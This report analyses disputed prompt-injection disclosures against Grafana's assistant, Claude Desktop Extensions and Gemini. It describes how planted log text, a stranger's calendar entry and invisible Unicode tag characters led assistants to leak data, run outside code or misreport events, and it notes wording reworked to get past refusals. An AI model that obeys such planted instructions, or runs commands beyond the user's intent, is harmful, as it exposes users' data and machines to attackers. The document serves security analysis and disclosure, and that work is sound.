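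Joe McManus, Grafana Labs' chief information security officer, answered the same day. He denied that the attack was zero-click or that it could run "silently, autonomously, or in the background". He said the attack could succeed only if the assistant pointed out the malicious instructions in the logs and the user still told it, more than once, to carry them out. He thanked Noma for its report but said there had been "no reasonable way to trigger an exploit".

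Noma stood by its finding. According to daily.dev's summary of an article on the exchange by the news site Dark Reading, Noma insisted that the attack took fewer than two steps and showed the user no warning. That could mean one step. If the summary is accurate and the user took that step, Noma had quietly given up the literal claim of "zero user interaction" but kept the more important claim that the user would not have noticed anything.

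The dispute is odd because the companies had worked on the problem together. SiliconANGLE reports that Noma's announcement praised the joint work as "an excellent example of researchers and builders working together". The two companies may have confirmed different things. McManus described a bug report that "mentioned an issue with the image renderer in our Markdown component" (Markdown is the simple notation the assistant uses to format its answers). Noma wrote that Grafana Labs had validated "the findings", which a reader would naturally take to mean the whole attack. Grafana Labs could have reproduced and fixed the image flaw without ever seeing the assistant obey a log entry unprompted.

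### The label and the events

Noma and Grafana Labs disagreed about both the facts of the attack and the definition of "zero-click". People who agree on what happened in an attack can still disagree about whether to call it zero-click, and the headlines mostly covered this disagreement over definition.

Even if Noma and Grafana Labs agreed that an engineer asked the assistant to explain an error, the assistant read the planted log entry, and data leaked, they could still disagree about whether to call the attack "zero-click". Noma could cite Microsoft's rating of EchoLeak, and Grafana Labs could cite the term's stricter meaning for phone spyware. The label matters little, because the engineer did nothing careless in either case.

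Now suppose that the assistant tells the engineer that the log contains malicious instructions, and the engineer orders it to follow them anyway, more than once. This would not be a zero-click attack under any definition in use. Even Adversa AI's loose definition covers only the victim's normal workflow, which does not include repeatedly overruling a security warning. Under CVSS 4.0, the first engineer's interaction would count as Passive and the second's as Active. CVSS 3.1 does not distinguish between the two.

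McManus's objection to the word "zero-click" therefore depends on whether his account of events is correct. If it is, Noma's headline was wrong by any standard. If Noma's account is correct, the headline was no looser than others in the field, and the attack was a realistic danger to anyone who used the assistant on logs that strangers could write to.

### Three disputed facts and the records that would settle them

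| Disputed fact | Noma's account | Grafana Labs' account | Record that would settle it | What the companies released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of requests by the user | Fewer than two steps | Repeated instructions | A full transcript, from the user's first request to the image request | Noma: a video demonstration. Grafana Labs: a written statement |
| Whether a warning appeared | None that the user could see | The assistant made the user aware | An uncut screen recording, and a count of warnings over many runs | Noma: the same video. Grafana Labs: no text or screenshot of the warning in its statement |
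| Version and settings tested | Not given in press accounts | Not given in its statement | Version numbers, the model in use, the image policy and the date of each test | Neither company supplied these to the press |

The video in Hackread's article is the closest thing to a public record of the attack. An unedited recording that starts with the user's first request could show how many requests the user made and whether a warning appeared in that run, but not how often the attack failed. A language model can respond differently to identical input, so an assistant might warn the user in nine runs out of ten and say nothing in the other. Both companies could then be describing tests they really ran. Even one run in ten without a warning would matter, because an attacker can try many times.

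CyberScoop's account of the research suggests another way to reconcile the two stories. In Noma's early attempts, the model recognised the planted instructions and refused to follow them, which is close to the behaviour McManus described. Noma later worded the instructions to avoid that refusal. If Grafana Labs tested with wording that the model still recognised, or with a newer model, its staff would have seen warnings and had to insist. This is a guess, but it fits both statements without supposing that either company made its story up. The dates of the tests and the exact model used would do much to confirm it or rule it out.

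The wording of the warning also matters. The claim that the assistant "made the user aware" of malicious instructions could mean that it displayed a plain alert, or only that it repeated the log entry in its answer and asked whether to continue. Few engineers would continue after a plain alert, but many would after the vaguer message, particularly during an outage, when they have asked the assistant for help because they want something done about the log.

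Outsiders can do little to settle the dispute. Grafana's core is open source, so a programmer may be able to find the old image check in an earlier release and confirm that it was faulty, but nobody disputes that. The assistant's behaviour depends on a model that a provider can replace at any time, and nobody outside can bring back the version that was running when Noma and Grafana Labs did their tests.

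Secrecy is a weak reason for not publishing the transcript, since by 7 April the fix was out and several news sites had printed the wording that got past the model's guardrails. Sasi Levi, who leads vulnerability research at Noma, told CyberScoop that such attacks are "effectively invisible" unless defenders monitor what the model was asked, what it retrieved and what it did. Levi was arguing for the kind of product Noma sells, but readers would need those same three details to decide between Noma's account and Grafana Labs's.

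### Bradley Smith's doubts about the deployment

Bradley Smith, deputy security chief at the security company BeyondTrust, was sceptical for different reasons. In CSO Online's *Zero‑click Grafana AI attack can enable enterprise data exfiltration* (2026), Smith said the finding "seems like mostly hype to me", because the technique was already well documented and it was unclear whether it would work against "a hardened Grafana deployment with standard enterprise network controls". Smith told SecurityWeek that the attack was not "a universal bypass of Grafana" but did demonstrate what can happen when AI components process untrusted input without enough architectural controls.

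Smith said exploitability depends on whether the customer has turned on the AI features, whether the network limits outgoing traffic, and how the installation takes in data from outside. The first condition rules out many Grafana users. According to Grafana Labs' documentation page *Manage your data privacy and security*, the assistant "isn't enabled by default" and customers must enable it separately for each stack, meaning each hosted installation. The attack is no less realistic for customers who did enable the assistant, because they did so to have it read their data.

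Limits on outgoing traffic could well have stopped the attack, provided that customers applied them to browsers. In TechNadu's *GrafanaGhost Exploit Exfiltrates Sensitive Grafana Business Data via Indirect Prompt Injection*, Smith advises companies to filter traffic from client browsers as well as from Grafana's servers. Browser filtering matters more here because the browser would have requested the image. A company that filtered only its servers' traffic would have missed the request, and so might one whose engineers worked from home on laptops outside the office network. Smith also advised customers to restrict image sources through the content security policy. The press accounts don't explain how that protection supposedly failed.

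Smith's doubts are about whether the data could get out after the model had obeyed the planted text, so they don't bear on how many times the user had to instruct the assistant. McManus's doubts are about the earlier step of getting the model to obey. Smith probably hadn't considered McManus's account, because CSO Online published Smith's comments before it had received any from Grafana Labs. If both were right, GrafanaGhost would have needed a persistent user and a poorly protected network, and few companies would have been at much risk. If only Smith was right, a company that had the assistant switched on and didn't limit images could have lost data because an engineer asked an ordinary question.

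### What neither company disputed

Both companies accept that the image check was faulty and that Grafana Labs fixed it quickly. Secure Blink, summarizing Noma's post, takes the speed of the fix as a sign that Grafana Labs saw a real security issue and not just a theoretical one. That is true of the image check, but the fix is weak evidence about the disputed part of the chain. Correcting a faulty test on web addresses takes little work, and a sensible company would do it whether or not anyone could reach the fault through the assistant.

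Noma's researchers told Underhill that the attack "was not observed as an active exploit in the wild", and McManus said that there was no evidence of exploitation and that no data had leaked from Grafana Cloud. The statement about leaked data covers only the hosted service. Many organisations run Grafana on their own servers, where Grafana Labs would not normally see an attack.

Infosecurity Magazine's *GrafanaGhost Exploit Bypasses AI Guardrails for Silent Data Exfiltration* opens by stating that the flaw "has been used by attackers", which contradicts both companies. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published an AI-generated summary in its database of AI incidents, *GrafanaGhost AI Vulnerability Enables Silent Data Exfiltration* (2026). It states that the flaw "enabled silent exfiltration" of company data without user interaction. A reader could easily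 conclude that somebody had lost data.

Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told several outlets that the technique required no credentials or user interaction. Later in April, Acalvio complained in a blog post that headlines such as "zero-click" had lacked nuance, and agreed with Grafana Labs that a user had to tell the assistant to act on the planted text, even after warnings. Acalvio was an outside commentator both times, so neither its first remarks nor its change of mind is evidence for Noma's or Grafana Labs' account.

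Noma's version lasted longer in the press. On 23 May, more than six weeks after McManus's statement, Levi discussed the research on The CyberWire's podcast episode *Ghosted by Grafana* (2026), and the show notes still said the attack worked "without requiring user interaction".

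## Claude Desktop Extensions: who answers for permissions the user granted

On 9 February 2026 LayerX, which sells browser security, published an attack in which a Google Calendar entry led Claude to run a stranger's code on the user's computer. Anthropic declined to fix it, saying that the user must have already installed the tools involved and allowed them to run without asking permission. In another dispute two months later, Grafana Labs blamed a user for continuing past a warning.

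### What the extensions are

Claude Desktop is Anthropic's assistant app for Windows and macOS. It can't run code on the computer until the user adds a tool for it, and a desktop extension is a simple way to add one. An extension packages a small program with a file describing the program's functions. The program communicates with Claude through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic released in 2024 for connecting AI models to tools and data. LayerX's demonstration used Desktop Commander, an extension that runs commands.

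Chrome confines its add-ons to a sandbox, but Claude's extensions run as ordinary programs. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes their access as "full system privileges". Geordie AI's *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability*, a blog post from an AI governance company, states more precisely that an extension has the same permissions as the person running Claude Desktop. If that person is an office worker without administrator rights, an attacker would not control the whole system, but could still read the worker's files and probably their saved credentials.

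Anthropic had a reason for this design. Its developer guide, *Build a desktop extension with MCPB*, recommends the format for work that needs direct access to files, installed programs or hardware. A strict sandbox would block much of that access, though a looser one might not. Rock Lambros, who runs the security firm RockCyber, pointed out in CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) that Anthropic had already built sandboxing for Claude Code, its coding agent.

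### One request and one calendar entry

In LayerX's demonstration, the user had connected Google Calendar to Claude and installed Desktop Commander. A calendar entry with a bland title listed steps for downloading code from a public repository and running it. LayerX did not hide or disguise the text. The user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it for me", and Claude used Desktop Commander to carry out the steps.

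Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, argues that a human assistant would have understood this as a request to sort out scheduling conflicts. That depends on who wrote the entry. A developer might well put a reminder to update and build a project in their own calendar, and be glad if Claude did it. A sensible human assistant would follow that reminder but question the same steps in a stranger's invitation. Claude ran the code without asking the user where the instructions came from.

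LayerX's report does not show the attacker getting the entry into the victim's calendar. CSO Online describes the entry as an invitation, the obvious route, but calendar settings affect whether a stranger's invitation appears automatically.

LayerX called the attack "zero-click" and wrote that it required "no user interaction", shortly after quoting the user's request. Many AI security firms would not count a routine request as a click, but this one gave Claude more latitude than the question that set off EchoLeak, because it told Claude to act on whatever it found. LayerX says that small changes in wording can greatly change a model's behaviour, yet it published only one request that worked. It did not show that asking for a summary of the day's meetings would have been enough. People do give agents vague instructions like "take care of it", so the demonstration is not far-fetched, but it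 applies to fewer users than the term "zero-click" suggests.

### Testing the 10 out of 10

LayerX wrote that the flaw "earned" a CVSS score of 10, and several news sites repeated the number as if it were an official rating. Paz had assigned it himself, using versions 3.0 and 4.0 of the standard, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. LayerX's report gives only the number, although FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include the vector, the list of metric values behind it, so that others can check the score.

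Under version 3.1, a flaw can reach 10.0 only if it needs no user interaction and its damage extends beyond the vulnerable component's own security scope. Suppose that the attack works over a network, needs no account, and causes a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The formula used for SearchLeak's scores then gives these results:

| User interaction | Attack complexity | Damage reaches another security scope | Score |
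|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Yes | 10.0 (Critical) |
| Required | Low | Yes | 9.6 (Critical) |
| Required | Low | No | 8.8 (High) |
| Required | High | Yes | 8.3 (High) |

Claude did nothing until the user made a request, so a plain reading of CVSS version 3.1 does not support the score of 10.0. The corrected score is 9.6, which is still Critical. The error matters more because it wrongly implies that the attacker could strike at will.

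The 8.3 is harder to defend. Under FIRST's rules, scorers assume any required setup is in place, so the attack doesn't count as complex just because the victim needed a connected calendar, a command-running tool and relaxed permissions. A high complexity rating would be fair if Claude often failed to follow the planted steps, but LayerX says it could trigger the flaw "reliably", without giving a success rate. Geordie AI suggested a range of 7.6 to 8.0, partly because of the configuration, which the standard excludes from the base score. It did not publish a vector either.

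The scope entry is the most debatable. Scope changes when a flaw in one component harms something that a different authority protects, as when code breaks out of a sandbox. Claude's extensions had no sandbox, and the operating system governed both the extension and the files it could damage, so the scope arguably did not change. With scope unchanged, the score is 8.8. The vulnerable component was Claude Desktop, which already ran on the user's computer, so it probably wouldn't help LayerX to argue that Google's servers are separate from that computer. The missing sandbox, LayerX's main complaint, makes the attack more harmful but may also lower its score.

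Under version 4.0, the request to Claude would normally count as Passive, or as Active if turning off approval prompts counted as subverting a protection. Anthropic in effect argues that it should. But the user changed a setting that Anthropic offered, probably long before the attack, and the rule about assuming the necessary configuration points towards Passive.

### Anthropic's replies

Anthropic first told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". It described Claude Desktop's use of MCP as a local development tool, and said that users choose which servers (the programs inside extensions) to run and what to let them do. After LayerX published, an Anthropic spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine that the attack would work only on someone who had deliberately installed the tools and let them run without prompts, and advised users to take the same care as with any third-party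 software. In a statement to Security Boulevard for *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar*, Anthropic said that the user's configuration choices and the system's existing controls define the security boundary.

The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth*, relying on LayerX, reports that Anthropic also decided against a fix because it would have limited Claude's freedom to combine tools. Anthropic doesn't make that argument in its published statements, which address who is responsible but not whether Claude behaved well.

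LayerX wrote that no confirmation prompt appeared. According to Anthropic's second reply, this was because the user had switched prompts off for Desktop Commander, a condition LayerX had not mentioned. Paz told CSO Online that Claude "may" pass work from one tool to another without consulting the user, which would be true either way. A screenshot of Desktop Commander's permission setting before the test would have shown whether prompts were off.

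The setting also affects Paz's comparison with other products. He said he had tested Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, and that each asked for permission before going beyond the user's explicit instruction. If Claude had standing permission to run commands and the others did not, he was comparing settings as well as products. His colleague Eyal Arazi made a sounder comparison, saying that most rival agents run inside a browser, so hijacking one does not give the attacker access to the computer's files.

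### What the user had agreed to

Anthropic's case is strongest for Desktop Commander, which users install deliberately so that Claude can run commands. Someone who then tells Claude to stop asking for permission has accepted that it will sometimes run the wrong command. Roy Ben Alta, chief executive of the AI vendor Oakie.ai, told CSO Online that agents are meant to chain actions together and that customers should control how they deploy them.

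But the user agreed to let Claude run commands for the user's own purposes, and LayerX's attack used that permission for someone else's. The install screen shows one extension's permissions, while the danger here came from combining a tool that runs commands with a calendar that strangers can write to. A user who approves each tool separately may never consider the combination.

Anthropic's advice to be careful about third-party software would not have prevented the attack either. Desktop Commander worked as intended and was not malicious. A user could have checked every line of its code and still lost data, because the harmful instructions were in the calendar.

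Anthropic had also offered extensions to people who weren't developers. In its 2025 launch post, *Desktop Extensions*, it said they made powerful MCP servers "accessible to everyone—not just developers". It said users could install from a built-in directory with "no searching GitHub or vetting code", and that its team would review submissions for quality and security. On its help pages, it told users that installing an extension was as easy as installing one in a browser. A company can make installation easy and still expect users to think before they install, but if it has encouraged non-developers to use a product, it is harder to justify rejecting a report because the product is a development tool.

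Anthropic later set a stricter standard of consent for Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that decides whether the user has authorised an action. Anything the agent chooses by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not permit deleting a batch of them. The check also blocks code copied from outside repositories by default. Under those rules, "take care of it" would not have authorised what Claude did in LayerX's demonstration. This shows that Anthropic could draw the distinction LayerX wanted, though Claude Code is a different product and the comparison doesn't prove that Anthropic's February decision was wrong.

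Koi Security had reported in July 2025 that Anthropic's Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes extensions let planted content run commands on the computer after the user asked Claude a harmless question. Anthropic's bounty programme confirmed the flaws as high severity, with a score of 8.9, and Anthropic fixed them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*. Those users had also chosen to install an extension that ran without a sandbox. But Anthropic's extensions ran arbitrary commands only because of a coding mistake, whereas users installed Desktop Commander to run commands. The distinction is reasonable, but it is narrower than the claim that users' configuration choices define the security boundary.

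Paz called for a "shared responsibility" model. The term comes from cloud computing, where the provider secures the data centres and the customer secures its accounts and settings. Paz did not say how he would divide responsibility for AI agents. One possible division would make Anthropic responsible for its defaults and for how Claude treats text from outsiders, the extension's developer for the code, and the user for the choice of tools. The demonstration would then be partly Anthropic's problem even if Anthropic's account of the permissions is correct.

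This division is harder to apply in companies, because the person who grants the permission may not bear the loss. An employee can install the tools, and an attacker can then take the employer's data. Employers can restrict extensions to an approved list, but according to Anthropic's help pages the list is off by default, and staff can install anything in the directory until an owner turns it on.

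### Workspace Trust

Microsoft had used a similar defence in 2025 against a report from the security company Tenable about GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant in Microsoft's editor, Visual Studio Code. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* explains that the assistant received the names of the files in the open folder along with the user's message, so an attacker could put an instruction in a file name. In the test, after the user opened the folder and typed any message, even a greeting, Copilot Chat ran a script from the folder that sent the contents of a file to an outside server.

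Tenable rated the flaw Medium and acknowledged that the attack did not work every time and that some actions needed the user's approval. An attacker could plant fewer files, but the victim then had to approve more actions. On 3 October 2025 Microsoft replied that this was not a vulnerability because the behaviour matched the intended design of Workspace Trust, the editor feature that asks users whether they trust a folder's authors. Tenable reproduced the attack again on 20 October, and two days later Microsoft said it was passing the information to its engineers.

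Microsoft's defence fits its case better than Anthropic's does. With Workspace Trust, developers are asked whether they trust the source of the text, which is where an injection comes from. That is roughly the right question, whereas permission to use Desktop Commander doesn't involve any decision about calendars. But a developer's answer may not mean much, since developers download other people's projects all the time and are unlikely to read every file name before clicking.

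### How many people had this setup

LayerX said the flaw affected more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions, but didn't explain how it had counted them. The demonstrated attack required a command-running tool, a connected calendar and prompts switched off, so all of those users were exposed to it only if they all had this setup. Geordie AI notes that the calendar connection is off by default and that users must install a command tool separately. Neither LayerX nor Anthropic published the number of users who had all three.

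Anthropic's data on Claude Code suggests that the last condition is not rare among people who let Claude run commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had either skipped permission checks altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The share for Claude Desktop could be lower, because Claude Code's users are mostly developers and may be more relaxed about commands than other people. The exposed group was probably a small part of Claude Desktop's users, but a larger part of those who had installed a command tool.

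Leaving the prompts on might not have helped much. Users approved 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, though most of those requests were probably harmless. Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was promoting a replacement for the prompts. Even so, the results weaken both sides' arguments. A permission that users grant by reflex is poor evidence of consent, and the single confirmation LayerX asked for would probably have stopped few attacks if it had looked like all the others.

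### What Anthropic has changed since

Anthropic's stated position did not change in the months after the report. In April 2026 the security firm OX Security reported that a design flaw in MCP let attackers run code on machines using it. Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*.

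In August Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on most individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user. Auto mode also sets aside any standing permission broad enough to let Claude run arbitrary code, the kind Anthropic said LayerX's victim must have granted. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week. It presented the change as a cure for prompt fatigue and did not mention LayerX.

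In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 720 injection attempts against its newest models in Claude Code with auto mode on, and none succeeded. Those attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, so attacks tuned against the newer ones might do better. Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk.

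Anthropic has also made smaller changes. Its developer guide now calls local extensions the "secondary distribution path" and recommends remote servers. According to Anthropic's current help pages, administrators can set each tool in a connected service to run freely, need approval or stay blocked, and individuals can have Claude ask every time. Users can still skip approval altogether, but Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* tells them to do so only if they "completely trust every action, connector, file, app, etc. involved". In February, Anthropic had advised caution only about the software. The newer warning also covers the content, and few people could trust everything in a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers.

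## Google Gemini and invisible text: when a flaw is called social engineering

Anthropic had defended itself by pointing to settings the user had chosen. Google made a different argument in September 2025, after Viktor Markopoulos of FireTail, a company that sells monitoring for AI systems, reported that a stranger could change what the Gemini assistant told people about their own calendars. Google said the attack could do nothing worse than deceive a person, and declined to fix it. It did not claim that the setup was unusual or that the victim had been careless.

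### Text that shows nothing on the screen

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each text character, includes a block of "tag characters" that mirror the basic English letters, digits and punctuation marks (the ASCII set) one for one. Software is supposed to display nothing for them, according to *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024), a post on the university linguistics blog Language Log. A person reading an email or calendar title therefore can't see a sentence written in tag characters.

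The application passes the language model the stored characters rather than the displayed text, and tokenization keeps the invisible tag characters. These correspond to the ordinary alphabet, so a capable model can often identify the letter each one represents. Security researchers call hiding text this way ASCII smuggling.

Models differ in how readily they follow such text. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, hid a one-word wrong answer in trivia questions and graded 8,308 outputs from five OpenAI and Anthropic models. Without a hint about the hidden text or a tool for running code, the models gave the hidden answer in at most 1.1% of cases. When Claude Opus 4 could run code and the developer's instructions mentioned the tag characters, it gave the hidden answer every time. An attacker who controls only an email cannot normally supply that hint.

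Graves did not test Gemini, which seems to need less help to follow invisible text. In August 2025, *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, reported that Gemini models since version 2.5 had often, but not always, followed instructions written in invisible tag characters.

### What Markopoulos showed

Gemini can read a user's email and calendar in Google Workspace, Google's office software. In FireTail's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, Markopoulos describes sending an invitation with the visible title "Meeting." When Gemini read the event to the invitee, it added that the meeting was optional, because the title also included this in invisible tag characters.

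He then replaced more important details, and Gemini gave a false description, meeting link and organiser. In one test it named a former US president as the sender. The hidden text in that test also told Gemini which email address to leave out, so Gemini was following instructions as well as reading a title aloud.

The victim did not have to accept the invitation. Markopoulos calls this his most worrying finding, since declining or ignoring a stranger's invitation is the usual protection. He also writes that Gemini processes the text "just by receiving the calendar object". His screenshots show only Gemini describing the event to the user, who had presumably asked about it, though asking would still be ordinary use.

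In another demonstration, an invisible instruction led Gemini to recommend a potentially malicious website for discounted phones, according to Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini*. FireTail also said hidden commands in email could make Gemini search an inbox for sensitive information, turning phishing into an "autonomous data extraction tool". Android Authority warned in the headline of *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) that the flaw could send a user's information to a stranger. But the demonstrations that Markopoulos and the press described only changed what Gemini told the user, and none sent private data to an attacker.

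### Google's two claims

Google told FireTail that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that acting on it "would not make our users less prone to such attacks", as quoted in BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*.

The claim about consequences fits the calendar tests. A false organiser name harms nobody until the victim relies on it, for instance by opening the false link and typing in a password. The claim also fits how Google's researchers describe the danger. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that planted instructions can make the model mishandle the user's "data or permissions". A reviewer looking for lost data or misused permissions will find neither in a false organiser name.

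"Can only" is too strong. A month before FireTail's report, Nassi, Cohen and Yair had described 14 attack scenarios against Gemini assistants, using emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. Some misused the assistant's tools, and others corrupted its memory. Google itself had warned in June that hidden instructions in emails and calendar invites could tell an AI to "exfiltrate user data or execute other rogue actions" (*Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy*, 2025).

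Tag characters can spell out any of those instructions. Whether Gemini carries them out depends on other safeguards, such as asking the user to confirm an action, and FireTail did not show that it could defeat those. Google could have given a better reason by arguing that invisible text is only a way of hiding an instruction, and that its other safeguards guard against harmful actions.

The claim about the remedy is literally true, because a filter doesn't make anyone harder to fool. But the same reasoning would count against Gmail's spam filter, since fraudsters can always write another message. FireTail's chief executive, Jeremy Snider, replied that eliminating social engineering risks makes users safer, and suggested that organisations consider switching off Gemini's automatic access to Gmail and Calendar in the meantime.

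The most charitable reading of Google's reply is that attackers have so many ways to mislead people that blocking one would hardly matter. That might be right, but the quoted reply gives no evidence for it.

### What the comparison with other assistants proves

FireTail tested six assistants. Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek followed the tag characters, while ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude did not. Infopackets attributes the difference to input sanitisation, which means removing suspicious characters before the model receives them. Later tests complicate this explanation:

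| Test | How the text was hidden | Followed it | Did not follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FireTail, 2025 | Tag characters | Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek | ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude |
| FireTail, January 2026 | Invisible characters attached to an emoji | Gemini, Grok (on the second attempt) | ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Meta's assistant |
| Graves, 2026 | Tag characters, with a hint and a tool for running code | Claude models | GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini, almost without exception |

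FireTail tested finished products, while Graves sent text directly to the models. Claude's models can evidently decode tag characters under the right conditions. The Claude app may have resisted because Anthropic filters its input or because the model rarely obeys such text without a hint, and outside testers can't tell which.

Two other products give clearer evidence that a company can protect users without changing the model. According to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, the models in Amp, Sourcegraph's coding assistant, obeyed instructions written in tag characters until Sourcegraph fixed the problem. Graves cites Rehberger's 2024 finding that tag characters could also carry hidden prompts into Copilot and help an attacker take data out through hidden links. Copilot resisted FireTail's test a year later, so Microsoft had probably changed something. The 2024 attack also shows that this technique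 can lead to more than social engineering, although it needed further weaknesses in Copilot.

Google could filter out tag characters without much difficulty. When Microsoft (2026) searched email for them, its first rule also caught the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which legitimately contain tag characters. A filter that recognises those flags can remove the rest. Graves warns that deleting every kind of invisible character would damage some Indian scripts and other emoji, but tag characters are easier to filter safely. Microsoft's search also found finance-themed phishing that used tag characters to get past email filters, so mail providers have reason to distrust them even if their users never use an AI assistant.

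Because a fix would take little effort, even a small reduction in risk would justify it. This weakens Google's decision not to make one, though it doesn't refute Google's argument, since Google never said a fix would be difficult. Amazon's security staff have argued similarly, calling such protections "fundamental components" of critical AI applications.

The emoji test in the table supports Google a little, because a filter for tag characters alone would have missed this variant. FireTail's *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) describes the contest as whack-a-mole. However, Gemini could not read the emoji's hidden text until the researchers explained the code in the visible part of the prompt. An attacker who had to include that explanation visibly in an email would lose most of the benefit of hiding the text. Gemini could read tag characters without an explanation, so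 blocking them would still have been worthwhile.

### A false alert in an email summary

Google had faced a similar finding two months before FireTail's report and responded differently. 0DIN, a programme that Mozilla set up in 2024 to pay researchers for reporting flaws in AI models, published the finding on 10 July 2025. *Google Gemini G-Suite Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) credits the researcher blurrylogic and gives 4 February as the disclosure date.

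Marco Figueroa, who manages the programme, explains the attack in *Phishing For Gemini* (2025). The sender writes an instruction in white or zero-size text, which the recipient can't see. If the recipient asks Gemini to summarise the email, Gemini adds a warning to the summary that looks like a security alert from Google, with a phone number to call. The email needs no link or attachment, so a spam filter has less to detect.

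This trick uses ordinary letters with unusual formatting. Android Authority confused it with FireTail's finding when it described ASCII smuggling as writing in the smallest available font. A suspicious reader can reveal white text by selecting it, but this doesn't work for tag characters. White text is also of little use in a calendar title because the sender can't choose the colour. A filter for tag characters would therefore have removed a way of hiding text that white text does not replace.

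0din rated the risk as moderate because the attack could spread through bulk spam but "still needs user interaction". The victim has to open the email, ask for a summary, believe the alert and make the phone call. Security Boulevard's *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing* (2025) is misleading where it describes Gmail's two billion users as at risk, since the finding concerned only people who used Gemini in Workspace for summaries.

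According to SC Media, Google said it had seen no sign of anyone manipulating Gemini in this way, and that it was "constantly hardening our already robust defenses". The statement did not commit Google to any specific change. Google did not tell the press that the attack was mere social engineering, although the harm, a false statement from Gemini that the victim might act on, was the same as in FireTail's case. The difference may be partly due to the audience, since a press office can promise to harden defences in general, while a reviewer has to decide whether to open a bug for a particular report.

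0din and Google agreed that the attacks depended on a gullible user. For that reason, 0din lowered its rating, while Google, in FireTail's case, gave no rating at all.

### Who does the deceiving

In ordinary social engineering, the attacker addresses the victim directly. A phishing email has a sender's address, a tone and perhaps a strange link, and security training consists largely of teaching people to check these. In its rebuttal, Google assumes that the victim of an invisible injection has the same chance to notice the attack.

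The suspicious text never appears on the victim's screen, and the false statement is part of Gemini's own answer. Naming a false meeting organiser may be more effective than showing an urgent alert with a phone number, because it doesn't require the victim to do anything. People might hesitate over the alert, but few question an assistant's answer about who called a meeting.

Google's argument has real strengths. The user must still act, and can decline to. In Markopoulos's tests, the calendar still showed the visible version of the event, so a user who opened it could have noticed the discrepancy. An attacker can also put a false link or claim in the visible text of an invitation, and Gemini would repeat it. Nobody would call that a flaw in Gemini, since a faithful summary of a dishonest message will contain its dishonest claims. If Google accepted every misleading answer as a vulnerability,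 it could not tell bugs in Gemini from false claims in what strangers write.

Google could distinguish flaws from social engineering by whether a person who opened the original would find what the assistant reported. A summary that repeats a visible lie passes this test because it matches the email. The hidden title and the false alert fail because Gemini attributes to the event, or to Google, something that no reader could find in the original. Google could fix these failures without protecting people from lies in general.

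Browser makers, including Google, already treat it as a security bug if a website can display a false address in the address bar, even though the victim still has to type in a password and could have been fooled by a convincing page at an honest address. They fix the bug because people rely on the address bar to judge everything else on the page. An assistant that summarises mail is starting to have a similar role, although users have less reason to expect it to be right, since assistants also make mistakes without any attacker.

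It is unclear how much more likely people are to act on a phishing message when it appears in a Gemini summary. A researcher could show one group an ordinary phishing email and another group the same message in a Gemini summary, then compare the share of each group that acts on it. If the shares were similar, Google's claim that a fix would not help would be much more plausible.

### Accepted in 2024, refused in 2025

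Google had earlier accepted the underlying problem as a valid bug. Rehberger reported on 22 February 2024 that hidden tag characters influenced Gemini, and Google passed his report to the product team. He says the hidden text worked less well then because the models were less capable. The same weakness had become easier to exploit by the time Markopoulos reported it.

In later work, Rehberger also demonstrated an attack that did not depend on the developer believing anything false. In August 2025, he put invisible instructions in a task description on the code-sharing site GitHub and assigned the task to Jules, Google's coding agent. Jules approved its own plan, added code that the visible description never mentioned, and ran it. A developer could have noticed the extra step in the plan.

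In November he found the same behaviour in Antigravity, Google's new programming environment, where hidden text in a file could make the software download and run a malicious program. He wrote in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* that Gemini 3, the model Antigravity used, was "exceptional" at reading invisible instructions.

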